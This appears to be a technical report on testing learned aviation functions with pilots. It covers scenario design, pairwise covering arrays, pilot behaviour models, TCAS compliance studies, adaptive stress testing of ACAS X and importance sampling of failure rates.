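| False alarms | Alerts sound on several good approaches, then on a bad one | Respond to every alert | The response to the justified alert is still fast enough |
| Wrong pilot input | The pilot selects the wrong one of two parallel runways | Notice the error on the display and correct it | The correction comes before the aircraft turns towards the wrong runway |
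| Incapacitated pilot | The pilot at the controls stops responding | A second pilot, if there is one, takes over | A safe outcome without any help from the first pilot |
| Two failures at once | Low sun misleads the network and the airspeed display fails | Secure the flight path first, then deal with the faults | A safe outcome, with both faults recognised |
| Changed behaviour after an update | A new version sounds its alert at a different point | Follow the briefing on the new version | Pilots used to the old version perform as safely as before |

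If the criterion is based only on the outcome, a pilot can pass by luck. A pilot who never noticed a drift may still land safely because a gust pushed the aircraft back. Alves and colleagues propose scoring an automated crew member on a scale as well as marking it pass or fail. The factors they suggest, which also suit a pilot, include how quickly and accurately the manoeuvre was flown, whether the aircraft stayed within its normal limits, and whether another action would have prevented damage.

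For a handover close to the ground, simple arithmetic can rule out some designs before any simulator runs. Suppose the aircraft, descending at 3.5 metres per second as before, loses 15 metres while changing from descent to climb, and must not go below 10 metres. The pilot then has to act by 25 metres. An alert at 60 metres leaves the pilot ten seconds, one at 45 metres leaves just under six, and one at 30 metres leaves less than a second and a half. Testers should concentrate their runs on the middle of this range, where the result is in doubt. If an alert at 30 metres is possible, the design needs a safeguard other than the pilot.

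Scenarios with silent failures need to cover several drift speeds, since pilots may take longer to notice a slow drift. If the error starts at a height of 150 metres and grows by half a metre per second, after 30 seconds the aircraft will be 15 metres off the centreline, in line with the edge of a 30-metre-wide runway, and only 45 metres above the ground. A sudden 15-metre jump in the error would produce the same deviation, but the aircraft would also make a turn that the pilot could feel.

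Testing a failure after long use takes a lot of pilot time. A hundred ten-minute approaches would take a pilot nearly 17 hours, and only one of them would include a failure. Testers can recruit pilots who already use a similar function, or spread the approaches over several days. Either way, the failure must not come when the pilot can guess it will, such as on the last run of the last day.

The function can also create a risk by working well outside its design domain. If it keeps giving accurate guidance in haze beyond the permitted limit, pilots may learn to ignore the limit. A useful scenario therefore lets the pilot exceed the limit without consequence a few times before the guidance fails.

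When the pilot and the automation disagree, either may be right, so testers need scenarios of both kinds. Alves and colleagues give the example of a pilot who moves the landing-gear lever by hand because he suspects a failed sensor. They want the automated co-pilot to question such an action instead of simply countering it, but also to override a pilot who is incapacitated or malicious. These demands conflict when the system cannot tell a sensible pilot from an incapacitated or malicious one. Tests of pilot incapacitation should therefore include healthy pilots who are slow to answer because they are busy.

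False alarms can make later approaches less safe. EASA suggests that developers may let users switch off a learned function so that its wrong outputs do not distract them. A pilot who has had three false alerts in a morning may switch the function off and fly the fourth approach without its protection. Testers should leave the switch available and record a disconnection as a test result rather than discard the run.

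EASA wants a system to tolerate user errors and help the user detect them, for example by checking the format of an entry or repeating it back before acting on it. A format check would catch letters typed where numbers belong, but not the wrong parallel runway, which is a valid entry. The wrong runway might be noticed only if the system repeats the entry back or the entry is compared with the clearance from air traffic control.

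When testers combine two failures, they should begin with pairs that share a cause or a consequence. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one false sensor reading set off several alerts, and low sun could affect both the network and the pilot. EASA is also concerned about cascades, in which one failure leads to others that the crew have not been trained to recognise.

A retrained model may be more accurate on average but make errors in new places, where pilots used to the old version do not look for them. Testers should therefore repeat the earlier scenarios with pilots who know the old version, since pilots new to both versions would not have the old habits.

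### Choosing among 65,536 combinations

A family fixes only the outline of a scenario, so many details can vary. Alves and colleagues list eleven variables that a simulation should cover at minimum. Four describe the situation: the starting state of the aircraft, the surroundings, the other actions available, and what the manuals and regulations prescribe. The other seven concern the pilot or the automated system: its goals, the features of the situation that stand out most, training and experience, expectations of the aircraft's systems, trust in them, awareness of their state, and beliefs about the other crew member.

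Testers can set the fuel level directly, but they can only influence a pilot's trust, for example by starting with accurate approaches or false alarms, and then measure it. The list might give eight factors for the landing system, each with four values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Overcast; high sun; sun behind; low sun ahead |
| Runway surface | Dry; wet; newly painted; covered in tyre marks |
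| Visibility | Well inside the limit; just inside; just outside; falling during the approach |
| Wind | Calm; headwind; steady crosswind; gusty crosswind |
| Error by the function | False alert; justified alert; slow drift without an alert; sudden jump without an alert |
| Height at which it starts | 300, 150, 60 or 30 metres |
| What the pilot is doing | Watching the runway; reading instruments; talking on the radio; reading a chart |
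| Pilot's experience of the function | First use; ten good approaches; a hundred good approaches; several recent false alerts |

These values can be combined in 4⁸, or 65,536, ways. If each combination takes ten minutes, one simulator running day and night would take about 15 months to fly them all.

Pairwise coverage reduces the number drastically. Testers choose the runs so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Three factors with two values each are enough to show how this works. They have eight combinations, but four runs contain every pair:

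| Run | Light | Runway | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sun | Dry | Watching the runway |
| 2 | High sun | Wet | Reading a chart |
| 3 | Low sun ahead | Dry | Reading a chart |
| 4 | Low sun ahead | Wet | Watching the runway |

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten two-valued factors have 1,024 combinations, but six runs can cover all pairs among them, according to the tables of Colbourn et al. (2010).

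The landing system has eight factors with four values each. They form 28 pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations of values, so the runs must cover 448 pairs of values. At least 16 runs are needed, because each run covers only one of the 16 combinations for any two factors. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that outside the simplest cases the smallest possible set of runs is generally unknown, so published tables often give a range. For a system of this size, Colbourn et al. give 19 to 22 runs.

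*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) later narrowed this range. It puts the minimum for seven factors with four values each at exactly 21 runs. Deleting one factor from an array for eight leaves a valid array for seven, so eight factors also need at least 21. The landing system therefore needs either 21 or 22 runs, and 22 are certainly enough. At ten minutes each, 22 runs take less than four hours, though building up a pilot's experience takes longer.

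The four-run example also shows the method's weakness. It covers every pair of low sun, a wet runway and a pilot reading a chart, but never all three together, which is when the network is most likely to make an error and the pilot is least likely to notice it.

In the full example there are 3,584 possible combinations of three values. One run contains 56 of them, so 22 runs contain at most 1,232, about a third. Among those that a pairwise array can miss are:

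- low sun ahead, a wet runway and a slow drift without an alert;
- a justified alert at 30 metres while the pilot is reading a chart;
- a sudden jump without an alert, after a hundred good approaches, while the pilot is talking on the radio.

Stronger arrays cover every combination of three or more values, but they require more scenarios as their strength increases. The ranges for the landing system again come from Colbourn et al.

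| Combinations covered | Number to cover | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every two values | 448 | 19–22 (now 21 or 22) |
| Every three values | 3,584 | 76–88 |
| Every four values | 17,920 | 304–508 |
| Every five values | 57,344 | 1,028–2,044 |
| Every six values | 114,688 | 4,112–7,225 |

How many combinations of conditions to test depends on how many must coincide to cause a failure. NIST reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, progressively fewer failures involve three or more, and none it has seen involve more than six. It concludes that testing every four- to six-way combination is, within reason, as good as exhaustive testing. For the landing system, up to 88 runs with real pilots are practical and 508 would be a large campaign of about 85 hours, while six-way coverage belongs in fast-time simulation.

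NIST's finding comes from ordinary software, and it is doubtful how well it applies to tests with pilots. Ordinary software normally gives the same result for the same input, so one run is enough to test a combination. Two pilots may respond differently to the same approach, and so may one pilot on different days. If 22 pilots fly one run each, testers cannot tell whether a poor result comes from a difficult scenario or a slow pilot, but a single pilot who flies all 22 will soon come to expect the failures.

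Dividing a factor into four values can also hide a fault that occurs in only part of one value's range. A network might misplace the runway only when the sun is between six and eight degrees above the horizon. A test with the sun at ten degrees would count as covering "low sun ahead" but miss the fault. For ordinary programs, NIST recommends checking what share of the code's branches the tests have exercised, and revising the values if it is well below 100 per cent. That check helps little with a typical neural network, because nearly every picture passes through the same code.

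A sensible plan would use the pairwise array as a base and add the dangerous combinations that the hazard analysis and incident reports have identified. The three combinations listed above would be among the first, and many pilots would fly each one. The number of pilots depends on how small a failure probability the runs have to demonstrate. To find dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of, testers can use automated search in fast-time simulation, which directs the runs towards failures instead of spreading them evenly.

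## How can a computer model stand in for a pilot?

A computer model can stand in for a pilot when the task is narrow and good records show how real pilots do it. Responding to a traffic alert is such a task, and engineers have simulated it millions of times. Supervising a learned landing function is much harder to model, because the result depends on where the pilot is looking, how much they trust the function and what they think it is doing. Even for traffic alerts, different assumptions about how often pilots follow them can change the estimated risk by a factor of three.

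### Six kinds of pilot model

Pilot models range from a single number to programs that imitate memory and reasoning.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | A delay and a manoeuvre | The same response every time | Slow pilots, and pilots who do not respond |
| Probability distribution | Records of past responses | A response drawn at random, or none | The reasons for the differences |
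| Control theory | The aircraft's dynamics and the error the pilot sees | Continuous movements of the controls | Whether the pilot is watching, and what the pilot decides |
| Task network | Tasks, their triggers and workload ratings | A timeline of tasks with peaks in workload | Misunderstandings and reasoning |
| Cognitive architecture | The rules and facts a pilot knows | Steps of thought and action, with their timing | Any knowledge the modeller did not write in |
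| Integrated tool | Several of these models, with the aircraft and its surroundings | A simulated crew at work | Whatever its component models leave out |

In the simplest model, the pilot waits a set time and then flies a set manoeuvre. For the landing system, that might be a four-second wait after the takeover alert, followed by a climb. An alert at 45 metres leaves just under six seconds, so every simulated pilot succeeds. If testers instead draw the delay from a distribution in which one pilot in ten takes more than six seconds, at least one approach in ten fails, even if the average delay is still four seconds. The distribution does not show why some pilots are slow. If the slow pilots are mostly those flying into low sun, which may also mislead the network, drawing the delay without regard to the light will understate the risk.

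Control-theory models describe a pilot who is already steering. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, review the main ones. In the best known, the crossover model, pilots adapt to the aircraft they are flying, so that pilot and aircraft together follow one simple law:

Y_h(jω) × Y_p(jω) = ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here Y_h is the pilot's response to an error that varies at frequency ω, Y_p is the aircraft's response to the pilot, τ is the combined delay and j is the square root of −1. The crossover frequency ω_c sets how quickly the pilot and aircraft together correct an error. The aircraft moves back at a speed proportional to the error a time τ earlier. If ω_c is 0.2 per second and τ is half a second, an aircraft 10 metres off the centreline starts to return at 2 metres per second, half a second later. The law holds only for frequencies near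 ω_c and in steady conditions, so it may fail after a sudden fault.

A task network models the flight as a set of linked tasks, each with a trigger, a workload rating and a chance of failure. A program such as IMPRINT runs the network many times with random variations. Many of these programs are based on the assumption that people have separate capacities for seeing, hearing, thinking and acting, so reading a chart interferes with watching the runway more than listening to the radio does. But Wang and Pinto point out that workloads are hard to add up, and modellers usually have to ask people to rate each combination of tasks. Very low workload can also harm performance, because bored people stop paying attention. A network that checks only for overload would rate a quiet approach as easy, even though that may be when a pilot is most likely to miss a slow drift.

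Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar are programs that simulate how people store and retrieve memories and apply if-then rules to reach a goal. A modeller might write the rule "if the guidance and the view outside disagree, go around". The simulated pilot can apply it only after looking at both and remembering what each showed. It can therefore make errors that nobody scripted, which is impossible when the pilot is modelled as a fixed delay. However, the modeller has to find out and write down everything the pilot knows.

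Integrated tools combine these parts. One project used IMPRINT to order the tasks of an approach and ACT-R to predict how a person would perform each one. NASA's MIDAS simulates people using cockpits and air traffic control displays, and includes models of workload and awareness. Work Models that Compute represents the work of people and machines, and can combine continuous flight with separate events such as a radio call. These tools suit the landing system best in principle, but each added part needs its own data.

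### A traffic alert from start to finish

Airborne collision avoidance has the longest record of large-scale simulation with pilot models. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and warns the crew about them. If a collision seems likely, it then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". TCAS uses hand-written rules rather than machine learning.

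The rules TCAS uses to choose an advisory include a pilot model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS projects a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot begins each after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. TCAS then chooses the gentlest advisory that gives enough separation, which is 400 feet in the paper's example.

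The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines a standard pilot for simulations. This pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory, then accelerates up or down at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If the advisory changes, the pilot responds in 2.5 seconds at 0.35g. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) uses the same values.

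From level flight, the standard pilot reaches the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute about eight seconds after the advisory. If the aircraft are due to meet 25 seconds after the advisory, the climb gains about 460 feet by then. A pilot who waits ten seconds before responding gains only about 335 feet, which is less than the 400 feet in the example. Because the designers and the testers assume the same five-second delay, a simulation with the standard pilot cannot show that real pilots are slower.

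A pilot model with a fixed reaction delay can still expose faults in the system. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, a 2017 paper, sorts simulated near-collisions into groups. In one group, the aircraft pass through the same height while a pilot is still reacting. By the time the pilots manoeuvre, following the advisories brings the aircraft closer together.

A model that only delays the pilot's response cannot represent a pilot who flies opposite to the advisory. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) cites the 2002 Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed an advisory to descend while the other, advised to climb, descended on a controller's instruction. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) treats each pilot's response as a choice in a game, but each simulated pilot can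 choose only once because the model omits later changes to the advisory.

### Encounters and the risk ratio

Testers also need realistic traffic. A computer can generate it from an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. One widely used US model is based on nine months of radar data. It is designed to produce dangerous encounters, which are rare in real traffic, and it weights each one by how likely it is to occur.

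The computer runs every encounter with and without the avoidance system and compares the chances of a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (weighted chance of a near-collision with the system) ÷ (weighted chance without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system doesn't change the risk of collision, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives ICAO's targets for systems equivalent to TCAS as 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 when it does. Earlier simulations estimated a ratio of about 0.125, roughly an eightfold reduction in risk, when one aircraft carries TCAS.

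### ACAS X: optimised tables and neural networks

ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, replaces the hand-written rules with a computed table. Engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the aircraft are in some state s, the system takes an action a, and chance determines the next state s′. They then calculate the value of every action in every state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

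R is the immediate reward, with a large penalty for a near-collision and small ones for disturbing the crew. T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The computer repeats the calculation until the values converge. In flight, the system looks up the action with the highest value, allowing for uncertainty about the positions of the aircraft.

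All the versions use such tables: ACAS Xa for airliners, Xu and sXu for larger and smaller unmanned aircraft, and Xr, still in development in 2022, for helicopters and air taxis. Engineers calculate the tables from a model of encounters rather than training them on examples, so the tables are not machine-learning functions in the sense used here. To save memory, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the ACAS Xu table, and those networks became a standard test case for formal proof.

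In their 2022 paper, Katz and colleagues tried adding instructions to speed up or slow down to the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance instructions. They described an encounter with seven variables, whose values combine into about 15.6 billion states, so the tables are large. They warned that a pilot may be unable to follow all three kinds of instruction at once, so adding speed instructions could make pilots less likely to follow the others. Stress testing of ACAS X would not catch this problem if it used the pilot model in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), in which the simulated pilot always follows instructions perfectly after a fixed delay.

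### How often pilots comply

Real pilots comply far less often than the standard pilot. Three studies examined compliance, and each counted it differently. Londner and Moss used US radar records from 2008 to 2016. In Europe, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar data for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reported results from experimental runs.

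| Study | What counted as complying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Londner and Moss | Moving the right way at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds (climb and descend advisories only) | 56%, or 62% without parallel approaches |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict method | Flying at the required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, adjusted method | Flying after 8 seconds at a speed the standard pilot could have reached by then | 55% |
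| Pritchett and Fleming | Complying fully throughout the run | 68% |

The strict European method can count even a standard pilot as non-compliant if the aircraft was moving the wrong way when the advisory sounded. It may also count too many responses as opposite to the advisory. But even after 16 seconds, compliance with climb and descend advisories never exceeded 33% by either the strict or the adjusted method. By the adjusted method, roughly another 40% of pilots moved the right way but too weakly. The US criterion would accept many of these responses, which may explain much of the difference between European and US compliance rates.

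Pilots did no better when an advisory changed to a stronger one or reversed direction, which is when the standard pilot model responds fastest. They followed fewer than half of these advisories correctly, although there were only about 30 cases.

Non-compliance is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet vertically. US crews may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, or if they believe following it would be unsafe.

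A model that starts when the advisory sounds leaves out pilots who never receive one. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% of airline flights had advisories switched off for at least five minutes, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode. TCAS was not operating at all on another 1.4%. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* reports from a simulator study that crews may also switch advisories off deliberately if they think the system is faulty.

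### What compliance does to the risk

Suppose that following an advisory cuts collision risk to 5% of its original level and ignoring it leaves the risk unchanged. If a share c of pilots comply, the risk ratio is 0.05c + (1 − c). It is 0.05 if everyone complies, 0.145 if 90% do and 0.43 if 60% do. Meeting the 0.18 target requires about 86% compliance. At 60%, even a system that removed all risk for pilots who follow it would lower the ratio only to 0.40, because most of the remaining risk comes from pilots who do not comply.

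An average compliance rate can also understate the risk if pilots comply least when the danger is greatest. For example, two kinds of encounter might be equally common, but one has three times the collision risk of the other. If pilots comply 40% of the time in the riskier kind and 80% in the safer one, average compliance is still 60%, but the risk ratio is 0.525 instead of 0.43.

Londner and Moss found this pattern in US airspace. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on those that point to it. An algorithm learned the links from 80,955 recorded encounters. Five variables directly affected compliance:

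- whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's climb or descent
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or to descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- how fast the aircraft was already climbing or descending

Pilots followed 77% of descend advisories but 44% of climb advisories. When an advisory called for reversing the aircraft's vertical direction during a parallel approach, only 7% complied. Nearly all of those advisories were to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

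The researchers then simulated nearly four million encounters with four pilot models. The first assumed that every pilot complied. The second assumed 86% compliance with every kind of advisory. The third assumed 66% compliance with climb and descend advisories and full compliance with the rest. The fourth used a separate probability from the network for each encounter instead of the 66%. The estimated risk rose with each successive model, although the last three used the same radar data. A designer who relied on an average compliance rate could therefore choose an advisory that looks safer but that pilots are less likely to follow.

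The fourth model is still simple. It assumes that pilots who comply do so with the standard delay and acceleration, because the radars took a reading only every 4.6 seconds and could not measure either accurately. The recordings also lack controllers' instructions, which were decisive at Überlingen.

Testers still need a pilot model when more of the flying is automated. Airbus offers autopilot and flight-director functions that help crews fly advisories, so a tester would have to model whether the pilot lets the autopilot continue. Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

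### Checking the models against people

A pilot model needs testing on people whose behaviour was not used to build it. Eraslan and colleagues compared a control-theory model with people flying a simple simulated aircraft. An autopilot with fixed settings flew the aircraft at first. When the aircraft's dynamics suddenly changed in a way the autopilot could not handle, a sound signalled the participants to take over with a joystick. Fifteen people, including one pilot, faced a severe change, and three faced a milder one.

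The sound came immediately, late, or when the model estimated that a pilot would have noticed the problem. The model makes that estimate from how fast the control surfaces are using up their remaining range of movement. The table shows how far the aircraft strayed from its target. The units are arbitrary, so the two changes should not be compared.

| Timing of the alert | Severe change: model | Severe change: people | Milder change: model | Milder change: people |
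|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 363 | 383 | 281 | 259 |
| Immediate | 319 | 354 | 297 | 236 |
| When the model would notice | 318 | 348 | 243 | 217 |

For the severe change, people's errors were 6 to 11% larger than the model predicted, and the three alert timings ranked in the same order. For the milder change, people's errors were 8 to 21% smaller than predicted. The model predicted the worst performance with the immediate alert, but people did worst with the late one. Three people are too few to settle the order, but the results suggest that a model can underestimate errors in one condition and overestimate them in another.

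The experiment did not test whether people would notice the problem unprompted, because the sound alerted them to it. They had been briefed to listen for the sound and responded in about a second. The comparison therefore supports how the model simulates steering after a takeover much more than how it simulates noticing the problem, which is what matters in a silent failure.

In a second experiment, ten of the participants supervised an adaptive autopilot, which, unlike a frozen function, adjusts its own settings in flight. The simulated F-16's control surfaces lost most of their effectiveness in two stages. Participants used a lever to set how far the autopilot held back to keep some control movement in reserve. With a person supervising, the aircraft kept more in reserve and followed its commands better than with any of the autopilots alone.

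This experiment tested the division of work more than it tested a pilot model. Eraslan and colleagues had taught participants which settings suited each level of damage. The computer also estimated the damage, which was supposed to be the pilot's job. To represent a less aware pilot for comparison, the researchers removed that estimate and replayed the same lever settings. They call their results a first step and want larger studies with better simulators and more experienced pilots.

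Wang and Pinto briefly describe a broader comparison that NASA ran over several years. Five teams modelled pilots making instrument approaches and taxiing at an airport, and tried to predict the pilots' performance or errors. The teams used ACT-R, ACT-R combined with IMPRINT, a version of MIDAS called Air MIDAS, a multitasking model called D-OMAR, and A-SA, a model of attention and awareness.

Two models of taxiing explain wrong turns differently. In a D-OMAR model, a pilot with several competing prepared intentions takes a wrong turn by acting on the wrong one. In an ACT-R model, wrong turns arise from interactions among the two pilots, the controller and the airport layout. Both models could match the same record of wrong turns yet give different predictions about whether a new display would prevent them. Matching past errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effect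 of a new learned function.

### What the models still lack

In their 2023 survey, Wang and Pinto concluded that the available models were not ready for this kind of work. They found cognitive architectures laborious to build, brittle and unsuitable for systematic verification. Statistical models are easier to build, but they carry over poorly to new tasks and may not scale to industrial systems. Most models also describe people using conventional automation that does a limited set of jobs, and few attempt to predict how a single pilot would perform in an airliner cockpit.

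Computer models of pilots are particularly weak on trust. There are many verbal theories of trust, but few that a computer can run. One of those few treats the operator as repeatedly choosing between manual and automatic control, with past choices affecting the next. Simulating a failure of the landing system after a hundred good approaches would need something like this, because a model without memory would respond to the hundred-and-first approach exactly as it did to the first.

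Pilots' beliefs are also hard to model. A pilot may think the function has detected a vehicle on the runway when it has not. Researchers have used a formal logic of belief to reconstruct the state of the Air France 447 crew, who believed none of their displays just before the aircraft crashed in 2009. But the researchers knew how that flight ended, while a tester has to predict what a crew will believe in a situation that has not happened yet.

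Models that learn from data could reduce the work of writing rules. The Bayesian network of TCAS responses is a simple example whose predictors are easy to inspect. A large neural network might pick up subtler patterns, but Wang and Pinto considered the use of such black boxes to verify human performance an open question. Researchers could also give a language model a description of the cockpit and ask what the pilot does next. Its answer might reflect what manuals prescribe rather than what pilots do, and radar records show how far pilots depart from the prescribed response to an advisory.

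Both approaches need records of pilots using the function under test. Before a landing system enters service, nobody has thousands of recorded pilot responses to its silent failures. Developers have to collect the first responses from real pilots in a simulator and set some aside to check the model's predictions.

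## How are dangerous interactions found among so many possible runs?

Engineers find rare dangerous interactions by steering fast-time simulation towards failure instead of choosing runs at random. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to an accident. Importance sampling uses the failures found to estimate how often they would occur. If a system is simple enough, formal proof can check every case in a mathematical model of it. The results of all three methods are only as reliable as their model of the pilot, and in the best-known aviation examples the simulated pilot always follows instructions or is left out.

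### Why random runs miss rare failures

Suppose the example landing system and its pilot have an accident on one approach in ten million. Random simulation would need ten million approaches, on average, to produce one accident, and that accident would not show whether there are other ways to fail.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for near-collisions involving ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. About 1.5 million random encounters were enough to compare the two systems. With both aircraft equipped, the risk ratio was 0.0028 for ACAS X and 0.008 for TCAS. But collecting enough near-collisions to study the remaining risk would have taken far more runs. The researchers compared random sampling with a guided search on 100 encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop.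 Random sampling found no near-collisions, while the guided search found more as computing time increased.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the surroundings and tries to make the system fail. At each step of a run it picks the disturbances, which can be anything the simulation would otherwise draw at random, such as a gust, a turn by another aircraft or the time a pilot takes to respond. Over many runs it learns which choices earn the highest score. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a fuller account of the method, sets three scoring rules:

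- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed reward.
- A run that ends safely loses points according to its miss distance, which measures how far it was from failure.
- Each earlier step adds log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

The algorithm uses the miss distance to judge whether it is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms favor realistic runs, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, which lowers the total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the reward for failure is large enough, the run with the highest total is the most likely failure found so far.

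For example, an aircraft using the landing system might leave the runway in two ways. In one, low sun (probability 0.1) coincides with a slow drift (0.01) while the pilot is reading a chart (0.2). The probabilities multiply to 0.0002, and their natural logarithms add up to about −8.5. In the other, a violent gust with a probability of 0.00001 strikes just before touchdown, and the logarithm is about −11.5. The algorithm ranks the first higher, which is 20 times as likely and more informative for the designers.

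To choose disturbances, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the runs as a tree that branches at every choice. From situation s, the algorithm either tries a new disturbance or repeats the known one with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, x) )

Here Q(s, x) is the estimated total score after choosing x in situation s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, x) is the number of times the algorithm has chosen x there. The first term favours disturbances that have scored well, the second favours those the algorithm has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

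The search does not need access to the system's internal state, so it could also test a neural network that nobody can interpret. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the algorithm chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of setting the disturbances directly. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the algorithm can return to any point and engineers can replay a failure.

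### What the search found in ACAS X

The researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X during its development. They fixed the starting positions for 100 encounters between two aircraft and ran 2,000 simulations of each. The search found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the algorithm then made near-collisions more likely, so these figures are not collision rates.

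Several failures depended on the timing of the pilot's response. In one, the aircraft crossed in height while a pilot was still reacting, as in the near-collisions described earlier. ACAS X reversed its advisory, but the delay in responding to the new one left too little time to avoid a near-collision. In others, a pilot kept flying the original plan during the delay and accelerated the wrong way before complying. Sharp turns and sudden climbs or dives towards the other aircraft also contributed, and most near-collisions had several causes.

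The three-aircraft runs exposed a fault in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while those two pass above and below it. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this rare problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

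A variant called differential adaptive stress testing simulates two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in only one. It would suit a retrained function, because it can show where the new version is worse than the old. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, searching 2,700 starting situations in each direction and keeping the ten highest-scoring runs from each. They found 28 near-collisions under ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 under TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

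One of the TCAS failures resembles the cycle of correction and renewed push on the Boeing 737 MAX. It took both the advisories and the pilots' delay in responding to produce it. Two aircraft approached head-on at the same height, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed. Following the advisories brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the new manoeuvres led to a third crossing and a near-collision.

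However, the simulated pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay. The search varied only their other manoeuvres, so it could not find an accident caused by a pilot who ignored an advisory. The simulation also left out the traffic alerts that warn crews before an advisory. This omission probably made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are.

### When the pilot's response varies

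A late response can be more dangerous than none. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes an encounter between two descending, turning aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. When both pilots responded in the standard way, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When one pilot did not respond, they still passed 450 feet apart. But when that pilot responded slowly, the system reversed its advisory just as the pilot began to follow the first one. The slow pilot's aircraft began to descend while the other was climbing, and they nearly collided. Simulating only the standard response and no response would have missed this danger.

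Stroeve used random variation rather than a directed search. This was enough because all 200,000 encounters started with the aircraft heading for a near-collision. The simulated pilots varied in how quickly and strongly they responded, and in some versions of the model they might not respond at all. Pilot performance usually contributed more to the remaining risk than sensor errors or the aircraft's flight paths did, and its effect was much larger than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa. The size of its contribution depended heavily on the pilot model.

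The encounters also show why variation should be included in the simulation itself. Safety studies have usually simulated each encounter once and corrected the result for altimeter errors afterwards. When Stroeve included those errors in the runs, the estimated probability of a near-collision in encounters with horizontal turns rose by 63% with ACAS Xa and by 5.6% with TCAS. A small altimeter error can change which advisory the system issues, which then changes the rest of the encounter.

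### From failures found to a failure rate

A directed search produces far more failures than real flying would, so testers cannot simply count them. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight, which is its real probability divided by the probability with which the testers sampled it:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over the failed runs

N is the total number of runs, p(xᵢ) is the probability of the conditions of run i in real flight, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test.

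Suppose the sun is low and straight ahead on 1% of real approaches, but testers include it in half of 1,000 simulated ones. They see 20 failures in the 500 low-sun runs and one in the other 500. They weight each failure by the real share of approaches with that sun condition divided by the simulated share. Each low-sun failure therefore has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the other has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weights add up to 2.38, which divided by 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 0.238%, or about one approach in 420. Counting the failures without weights would give 2.1%, nearly nine times as much. Ordinary random sampling would have included only about ten low-sun approaches and would probably have missed the low-sun failures.

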